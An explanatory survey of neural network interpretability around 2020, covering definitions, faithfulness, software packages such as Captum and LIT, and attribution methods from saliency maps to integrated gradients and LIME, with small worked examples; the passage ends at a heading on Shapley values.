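# Neural network interpretability tools around 2020: what they did and how far they were from understanding a network

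## What did it mean to interpret a neural network in 2020?

Neural network interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. Researchers never agreed on a much narrower definition, and the term came to cover two quite different projects: explaining to a person, such as a doctor or a judge, why a network gave a particular answer, and working out, neuron by neuron, what calculation the network performs. By 2020 researchers and companies had released software for both.

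### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds the colour values of every pixel and the output list holds a score for each possible label. The calculation runs in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of neurons (some papers call them units), and each neuron outputs one number, its activation:

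activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are activations from the layer before, the w's are weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total. Taking the maximum with zero turns negative totals into 0; other networks use slightly different cut-offs. Suppose two earlier neurons output 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −2, and b is zero. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second earlier neuron's output drops to 0, this neuron's output rises to 1.5. A neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

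Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They start from random values, run the network on training examples, and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They then use calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A program shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many times. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) points out that a single loss is an incomplete description of any real task. The loss also doesn't reward weights that a person could read.

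The owner of a trained neural network can look up every weight and record every activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Practitioners understand that code well, but not the millions of weights that training fills in.

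Lillicrap and Kording argued that neural networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, and object recognition may be even harder to condense, since knowledge of the visual world consists largely of particulars, such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not easily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions. The argument rests on the premise that understanding requires a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording held that premise only "so far", and allowed that someone might eventually understand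 an ImageNet network.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) argued in *Explaining Explanations* that a printout of all a network's operations and parameters (its weights and constants) is a complete explanation but useless to a person. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to label one picture. Gilpin and colleagues saw the whole difficulty as making an explanation both complete and readable. The problem remains with newer networks. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers can comprehensively measure and manipulate the internal operations of language models but still lack an agreed framework for making sense of them.

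### The networks under study

Most work on images concerned convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in a picture. The most closely studied was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered it in the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It has 22 layers with weights, takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and scores it against 1,000 categories. It has about 6.8 million parameters, which was few for the time.

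Language models mostly used the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Its layers combine ordinary neurons with attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes a set of proportions over the tokens it can draw on, adding up to one, and outputs a mixture of their vectors in those proportions:

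output for token i = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

Here each v is a vector computed from one token, and each α measures how well that token matches token i. The α's change with each input, but the learned weights that produce them stay fixed after training. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that different heads clearly perform different tasks, and that attention might therefore make models easier to interpret.

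Three transformers recur in the literature of the period. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018) fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides of the gap. It came in two versions, one with 110 million parameters (12 layers of 12 heads) and one with 340 million (24 layers of 16). OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict the next token from only the text to its left. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, with 96 layers of 96 heads, or 9,216 in all (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

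### Explaining a prediction, or recovering the algorithm

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave the standard picture of explaining a prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The paper's tool, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares this list with medical knowledge about flu and decides whether to trust the prediction.

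An explanation of this sort can be useful without showing how a model works internally. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was not a neural network, but LIME treats all models the same way, since it needs only their inputs and outputs. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME's explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Readers could predict from this that the classifier would have trouble with posts from elsewhere, which they could not have learned from its accuracy alone.

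Interpreting a network could also mean recovering the algorithm it runs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a trained network much as a biologist studies an organism, by examining individual neurons and even individual weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. They worked mainly on InceptionV1 and looked for circuits, small groups of connected features whose weights can be read as a meaningful calculation. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when a researcher edits its weights, and if the prediction fails, the understanding was wrong. This test does not involve the people who might use the network's output, such as doctors or judges.

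Olah and colleagues were in effect betting, against Lillicrap and Kording's premise, that a person might come to understand a network part by part without having a short summary of the whole. They conceded that claims about circuits cover far less than claims about a model's overall behaviour, and that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

Other writers drew similar distinctions but divided the subject differently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which conveys other useful information about it. Gilpin and colleagues separated explanations of processing (why did this input lead to that output?) from explanations of representation (what information does the network contain?), and compared them to a program's execution trace and its data structures.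 The two distinctions do not match. A picture of what excites a neuron counts as after-the-fact explanation for Lipton and as an explanation of representation for Gilpin and colleagues. A tool should be judged by its intended use. A list of symptoms may help a doctor without explaining any of the algorithm, while a correct reading of forty weights may not help the doctor at all.

### Local and global, post hoc and by design

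A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrated the first with the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application, and the second with the key features that govern how galaxies form. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) added a category between the two, for explanations that cover a group of similar inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a feature that matters across a whole dataset may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa, so a local explanation does not necessarily apply to the model in general.

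"Local" here refers to the range of inputs a finding covers, which is easy to confuse with the part of the network under study. A finding about one circuit in InceptionV1 describes a tiny part of the network, but if it is correct, it holds for every photograph.

The other standard distinction is between explaining a model after training, called post hoc explanation, and restricting the model from the start so that people can read it, for instance to a handful of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that only the second approach is acceptable in medicine and criminal justice. A post hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Rudin's main example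 was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately.

The COMPAS comparison is strong evidence about data whose columns already mean something to a person. It is weaker evidence about photographs. Rudin accepted that deep networks bring major gains there, but held that designers could build some forms of readability into them without losing accuracy. Lipton observed that even models meant to be readable by design can be hard to follow, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. They cited attention,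 which some researchers had counted as readable by design until experiments put that in doubt. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still separates the two approaches, and uses Lipton's categories to sort the models that are readable by design.

Networks such as InceptionV1 and GPT-3 already existed, so any explanation of them had to be post hoc, including one that a researcher read off the weights.

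### Faithful and plausible

Rudin's complaint depends on the idea of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg tried to define as how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. They distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Many papers treated the two as the same, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought this dangerous. A judge given a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one given no explanation, because the judge will act on reasons the model never used.

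An explanation can help users without being faithful, that is, without matching how the model works. In one invented case, a tool claims to mark the words in a text that drove a model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the silly ones, and they make better decisions even though every explanation is false. Neither user performance nor human ratings can therefore establish faithfulness. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

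So how could anyone measure it? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They did not endorse these assumptions, and the first looks doubtful because matching outputs are weak evidence of matching computation. In an example of Rudin's, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. If the second model were used to explain the first, the explanation given to a defendant would be "you will be arrested because you are black", even though the first model never used race.

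Jacovi and Goldberg agreed with Rudin that a perfectly faithful explanation was probably unattainable, since any simplification loses information. Unlike Rudin, they concluded that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful. This seems the better response for networks that no short list of rules can replace, but nobody had yet built a scale for measuring faithfulness. Later work still distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) tested the common belief that the two trade off, and its results suggested that a method could do well on both, although it judged plausibility against explanations that GPT-4 wrote in the role of an expert. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns a much newer kind of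 tool, takes this distinction and the idea of degrees of faithfulness directly from Jacovi and Goldberg.

### Why demand rose

Some systems need no explanation, either because their errors do little harm or because long experience has shown that they can be trusted. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of sorting mail by postal code. People need an explanation when the formal goal of training leaves out something they care about. Lipton retold a case from medicine in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

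By the late 2010s models were entering many such settings. Courts used risk scores, lenders used credit models, and Rudin reported cases of people wrongly denied parole. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Zhang and colleagues explained that its Article 22 gives people the right to contest automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which is hard to honour if nobody knows how the system produced the decision. They added that drug regulators usually want a biological mechanism as well as trial results, so how a network produces its output also matters when it is used to propose drugs. In February 2020 Dao and Lee counted about 18,500 Google Scholar results for neural network interpretability since 2012.

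Meanwhile, networks were growing faster than anyone could study them. Brown and colleagues reported that the largest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. Their own model, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as the largest of these, and roughly 25,000 times as many as InceptionV1.

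## Which tools could a researcher or engineer use?

By 2020 an engineer who wanted to explain a network's output could usually download a free package instead of rebuilding a method from a research paper. Most networks were built and trained with one of two software frameworks, Google's TensorFlow (often through a simpler interface called Keras) or Facebook's PyTorch. Some interpretability packages were libraries that programmers called from their own code, and others opened an interactive page in a browser. Google released one of the interactive packages in September 2018 because, as Wexler (2018) explained in *The What-If Tool*, testing "what if" scenarios often meant writing one-off code for each model, which was inefficient and hard for non-programmers.

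Eleven well-known packages were in use between 2018 and early 2021:

| Package | Maker | First release | Framework | Data | What it shows | Looks inside the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | University of Washington | 2016 | Any | Tables, text, images | A score for each part of an input | No |
| SHAP | University of Washington | 2017 | Any, with faster versions for some model types | Tables, text, images | A score for each part of an input | Rarely |
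| What-If Tool | Google | 2018 | TensorFlow, or any model inside a Python function | Tables, text, images | Effects of editing an example; fairness measures | No |
| iNNvestigate | TU Berlin and others | 2018 | Keras | Mainly images | Heat maps from many attribution methods | No |
| InterpretML | Microsoft | 2019 | Mainly non-neural models | Tables | Models readable by design; input scores for others | No |
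| Alibi | Seldon | 2019 | Any; some methods need TensorFlow | Tables, text, images | Changes that would alter a prediction | Rarely |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | 2019 | Varies by method | Tables, text, images | Rules, typical examples, contrasts | Rarely |
| tf-explain | Sicara | 2019 | TensorFlow 2 | Images | Heat maps; activations of a chosen layer | A little |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Allen Institute for AI and UC Irvine | 2019 | AllenNLP, which runs on PyTorch | Text | Word scores; edits that change or keep a prediction | No |
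| Captum | Facebook | 2019 | PyTorch | Any | Scores for inputs, layers and neurons | Yes |
| LIT | Google | 2020 | Any | Text | Word scores, attention, error patterns, edits | Partly |

Most of these packages scored how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Only Captum also had a full set of methods for scoring hidden neurons. LIT could display attention and a model's internal vectors, and tf-explain could display the activations of a user-selected layer. Researchers who wanted pictures of what a neuron responds to had to use separate projects, such as Lucid and OpenAI Microscope. In *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), Li, Xiong and colleagues described tf-explain and Captum as mainly gradient-based tools for scoring features. They classed InterpretML and AI Explainability 360 as general machine-learning libraries that did not cover deep networks, though both include some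 methods that work on any model.

Many of the methods came from computer vision. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, found that most interpretability research had focused on images, with much less on text and time series. As a result, the methods did not always carry over easily. A black image is a natural baseline for a photograph because it contains nothing to recognise, but there is no obvious blank sentence. AllenNLP Interpret used a sequence of all-zero vectors, which corresponds to no words.

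Packages that worked with any framework, such as LIME, had access only to a model's outputs. A tool that examined hidden layers generally had to hook into one framework's internals, so people who had built their networks in another framework couldn't use it. *A meta-tool for cross-framework access to PyTorch and Tensorflow visualisation methods* describes metaNNvis, software built to get around this by letting people apply Captum's methods to TensorFlow models and a TensorFlow package's methods to PyTorch models.

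### Captum, a code library

Facebook built Captum partly because existing packages, including Alibi and InterpretML, had too little support for PyTorch. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) divides the package's methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores the inputs by their effect on an output. Layer attribution scores all the neurons in a hidden layer by their effect on an output. Neuron attribution scores the inputs by their effect through one hidden neuron.

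The documentation, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, applies all three to a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two outputs. For one example input, measured against a baseline of zeros, Captum explains the first output as follows:

- **Primary attribution:** the three inputs score 0, −0.22 and −5.20, so the third input did most to lower the output.
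- **Layer attribution:** the three hidden neurons score 0, −0.35 and −4.96.
- **Neuron attribution**, for the second hidden neuron: the three inputs score 1.34, 0 and −1.68. These add up to roughly the −0.35 that the neuron scored above.

The first input raised the output through the second neuron and lowered it by the same amount through the third. The two effects cancelled, so the input scores zero in the primary attribution, as if the network had ignored it. An engineer who looked only at input scores would not see either effect.

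Even so, a list of important neurons gives limited insight into a network because it doesn't show what those neurons respond to. Kokhlikyan and colleagues left the question of what information single neurons or groups of neurons encode to future work. They did test layer attribution on a small network that predicted Boston house prices, and the scores for the ten neurons in its last layer aligned with the learned weights. This is a weak test, because a neuron's contribution in a final linear layer is roughly its weight multiplied by its activation.

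Captum's methods all took their inputs in the same form, so a user could swap one for another with little new code. Many methods still required the user to choose a baseline, and the scores depended on that choice. Captum also came with two metrics for checking the quality of the scores.

Some methods were slow. Integrated gradients, one of the most popular, computes the gradient at many steps between a baseline and the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran it with 2,990 steps on one 224-by-224-pixel image, using VGG19, a standard image classifier. It took 41.62 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), 26.41 on four and 15.06 on eight. They also timed feature ablation, which blanks out parts of the image and measures how the output changes. It took 140.4 seconds on one GPU, 38.39 on four and 22.02 on eight. Using eight GPUs instead of one cut the time by about 64% for integrated gradients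 and 84% for ablation.

These times reflect a workload closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a newer library for language models, reports that an attribution usually needs 5 to 20 gradient computations or 10 to 100 runs of the model, which take seconds. But the timings explain why so much of Captum's engineering went into splitting large jobs into pieces that fit in memory.

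Captum also came with an interactive tool, Captum Insights. In one demonstration, a network received a photograph and a question about what was in it, and answered "elephant". Captum Insights added up the scores for the photograph and the question separately to show which had influenced the answer more.

### AllenNLP Interpret, for language

Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) wrote in *AllenNLP Interpret* that most existing interpretation code was for vision, or for one particular model or task, so developers of language models rarely used interpretation methods. Their package offered five methods and covered six tasks, from reading comprehension to working out which person a pronoun refers to.

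Three of the methods use gradients to score how much each word influenced a prediction. Wallace and colleagues gave BERT a sentence with a missing word, about someone rushing to the emergency room to see "her patient". BERT's top guess was "nurse", at 47.1%, while "doctor" got 10.0%. The scores suggested that "her" and "emergency" had influenced the guess most, and a developer might want to know about the gender association between "her" and "nurse".

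The other two methods edit the text. HotFlip uses gradients to find word swaps that change the prediction. In a favourable review that ended by recommending a story "to anyone", replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" turned the predicted sentiment negative. Input reduction removes as many words as possible without changing the prediction. For a model that labels names, the words "in downtown" were enough to keep the location label. These edits are better evidence than word scores in one respect, because anyone can check their effect by running the model on the new text. But Wallace and colleagues noted that the reduced texts are usually nonsense, and a model's behaviour on nonsense may be a poor guide to how it handles normal sentences.

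Replacing the model in an existing demonstration took one line of code, provided that the new model was also an AllenNLP model.

### LIT, an interactive interface

LIT, the Language Interpretability Tool, puts many kinds of analysis on one browser page: a table of examples, accuracy figures, word scores, attention patterns, a map of the model's internal vectors, and an editor for changing the text. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that no single technique was enough to understand a model's behaviour, and that moving between separate tools could take days.

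They demonstrated it by asking whether a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative can cope with negation. The session went like this:

1. The user loads a standard set of film-review sentences and searches for the word "not", which finds 56 of them.
2. The metrics table shows that the model classified all 56 correctly.
3. To check whether this success is robust, the user selects one negative review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie."
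4. Heat maps over the words suggest that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most.
5. The user deletes "not", and the prediction becomes strongly positive.
6. The user restores "not" and changes "ultimate" to "worst". The prediction becomes mildly positive, which is how most people would read the sentence.

The last two steps provide most of the evidence. The heat map only helps a user choose which words to try changing, and the edits show that those words affect the prediction. Three versions of one sentence aren't enough to establish that the model handles negation in general, but a user could test other sentences the same way within minutes.

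LIT's most striking result came from sorting examples into groups and counting errors, which required no view of the model's internals. Tenney and colleagues loaded a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to, along with test sentences that each mention a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. They then selected the sentences about occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers were women. When the pronoun in these sentences referred to the worker, the model got 83% of the male pronouns right but only 37.5% of the female ones.

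A third case did use internal vectors. A summarising model had wrongly written that the cricketer Alastair Cook lost the captaincy to a "former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples whose internal vectors were closest to those of the error. They contained the word "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, so the model may have picked up the phrase from its training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody retrained the model without those examples to see whether the error went away.

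To connect a model, the user writes a short Python wrapper that declares what the model takes in and what it returns. LIT reads the declaration and opens the panels that apply. If the wrapper returns internal vectors, the map of vectors appears. This makes LIT flexible, but it can show only the internals that the wrapper passes on. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that LIT lacked the deep access of Captum or AllenNLP Interpret, and that methods such as integrated gradients needed extra code. They added that the interface could handle only about 10,000 examples at once and was not directly useful for monitoring a model during training. tf-explain could monitor training, and Theodo's *Introducing tf-explain* recommended looking at heat maps in the first three passes through the training data to catch a bad run before it wasted hours.

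### What became of the packages

Captum is still being updated, with releases running from version 0.1.0 in October 2019 to version 0.9.0 in April 2026 (piwheels, *captum*). Its developers have added methods that do more than score inputs and neurons. Version 0.4 introduced tools that explain a model in terms of human concepts (Meta AI, 2021), and later versions can also trace a prediction back to influential training examples. The developers retired Captum Insights, the interactive part of the library, after version 0.8.0.

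Google renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool in December 2022. PAIR, the Google research group behind it, lists support for images and tables as well as text in *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. The project then turned to language models that generate text. PAIR's *Releases* describes word scores in version 1.1.1 for debugging prompts to models such as Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The latest version came out in December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). The older What-If Tool has been even less active, although ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded a change to its code as late as September 2024.

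AllenNLP Interpret ended along with AllenNLP, the library it belonged to. AllenNLP's developers announced that they had stopped adding features and would fix bugs only until 16 December 2022, because the field was moving quickly and they wanted to work on other things. The final release came out in October 2022.

The two TensorFlow packages declined more slowly. iNNvestigate's developers rewrote it for TensorFlow 2, but by March 2026 the newest version listed in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate* was more than two years old. tf-explain's newest version was more than four years old by June 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tf-explain*. Neither project formally shut down, but starting new work with either today would be risky.

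For scoring inputs, an engineer in 2026 uses much the same techniques as in 2020, but in better-maintained software. Interpreto, the newer library that Poché and colleagues describe, includes ten attribution methods, nine of which date from 2019 or earlier, including LIME, a version of SHAP, and integrated gradients.

### Newer tools for looking inside

The bigger change has been in software for studying a network's internals. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets researchers save, remove or replace activations while a language model runs, as *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. A researcher can save an activation from one sentence, insert it while the model processes another, and see whether the output changes. This directly tests a neuron's contribution, which Captum's layer scores estimate.

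*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces the design of TransformerLens to Garçon, a closed-source library, so at least one group had such a tool before the public did. NNsight offers similar access to a model's internals and isn't limited to transformers. Neuronpedia is an interactive reference site where people can look up the internal features of various models. Large models have so many parts that the relevant ones are hard to find. To help with this, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that traces a prediction backwards from the top layer and shows only the components that mattered for it.

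Interpreto combines the older approach of scoring words with the newer one of finding "concepts", patterns of activation that recur across many texts. It splits a network at a chosen layer, runs a set of texts through the first part and records the activations. It then breaks these down into concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model can suggest a label for each concept, and Interpreto can estimate how much each concept affects the output.

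Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which this helps. A developer is trying to fix a model that recognises emotions. Many of its predictions are wrong, even though the highlighted words look sensible. The concepts suggest that the model is confusing fear and sadness, and the developer then discovers that two data sources had numbered the emotions differently.

The labels are often poor. Poché and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from a small language model using 100 news items, in a run that took under three minutes. Five of the first ten labels meant "names", such as "Entity Names" and "Named Entity Indicators". Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be vague and redundant, and depend heavily on the prompt given to the labelling model. When a concept makes no sense, the problem may be in the network, the extraction method or the label, and they know of no way to tell which.

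## How did tools score the inputs behind a prediction?

Most of the packages described so far produce attributions, which are scores for the parts of an input. Some attribution methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each input, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. Other methods remove parts of the input and run the network again.

The methods often disagree, and a very small function is enough to show why:

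f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

This works like a lamp with two switches in series, which lights only if both are on. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output has risen from 0 to 1. How much of that rise should each input get credit for?

### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case. If a model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S for a class:

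S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Simonyan and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map, taking the largest value among the three colour channels. A single backward pass produces the whole map.

For x₁·x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. At (1, 1), both are 1.

An input's gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to that input, which can differ from how much the input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and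 $1,000 into the second, the first provides $105,000 of the final $115,000. The method known as gradient × input calculates these contributions by multiplying each gradient by its input.

In that linear model, the contributions add up to the output. For x₁·x₂, gradient × input gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1.

Another drawback of multiplying by the input is that a black pixel always scores 0 if the number 0 represents black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that the map for a black ball on a white background would then never highlight the ball, even when the network had classified it correctly.

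Raw gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because there were no correct maps for comparison. For x₁·x₂, the noise averages out, so SmoothGrad leaves the gradients unchanged.

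### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took gradients at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Such a layer outputs a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every activation in every feature map.
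2. Average the gradients over each map Aᵏ to get one importance value, aₖ, for the whole map.
3. At each position, add up the activations multiplied by their importance values, and replace negative totals with 0:

heat map = max(0, a₁A¹ + a₂A² + …)

Suppose the first map has an activation of 4 and an importance of 0.5 at one position, and the second has an activation of 3 and an importance of −1 there. The total is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × −1) = −1. The heat map shows 0 at that position because Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0, reasoning that those positions probably belong to some other category.

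In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for the label "boxer". Guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same map for both labels. But Grad-CAM's map was only 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes mattered, so they multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map to recover such details. Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out like an image, so it cannot score the inputs to x₁·x₂ or the values in a table row.

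### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also miss an input that clearly mattered. Consider a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In a network with a single input, x, the output might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient × input give x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

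Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x scores 1/2 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

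For x₁·x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). The gradient for x₁ at each point is t, which averages 1/2, so x₁ scores 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 1/2, so the two scores add up to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed gradients at 20 to 300 points to approximate the integral, but up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advised developers to check that the scores add up to roughly the change in output, and to use more points if they don't.

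Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The scores showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. When the researchers investigated, they found that the network wasn't properly combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

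DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also handles saturation. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline input, and propagates the differences back to the inputs in a single pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good, faster approximation to integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply activations together, as in x₁·x₂.

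### Removing parts of the input

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct label, and repeated this with the square in different places. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". This method is called occlusion, and its formula is simple:

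scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

For x₁·x₂, replacing either input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore scores 1, and the total is again 2.

Occlusion can also give inputs too little credit. Shrikumar and colleagues described a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). For inputs of 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1, setting one to 0 doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. Covering a larger area at once can reveal such joint effects, but the result then depends on the size of the area. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps picked out the main subject of an image only when they used larger squares.

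LIME, the tool from Ribeiro and colleagues that listed symptoms for a flu diagnosis, removes several parts at a time:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model g to the results, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

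The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between a copy z and the original x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. For x₁·x₂ there are only four possible copies, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. If σ is so large that all four count equally, the best fit is g = −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2. Both scores are then 1/2, but g gives 3/4 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1. If σ is very small, the fit approaches g = −1 + x₁ + x₂, and both scores approach 1. The choice of σ, which has no obviously correct value, can therefore move each score anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

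Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no choice of patches can explain this, because the tint is everywhere. The model may also be too non-linear for any linear model to fit it well, even close to the original input. And LIME took about ten minutes to explain one image prediction by an Inception network.

### Shapley values and SHAP

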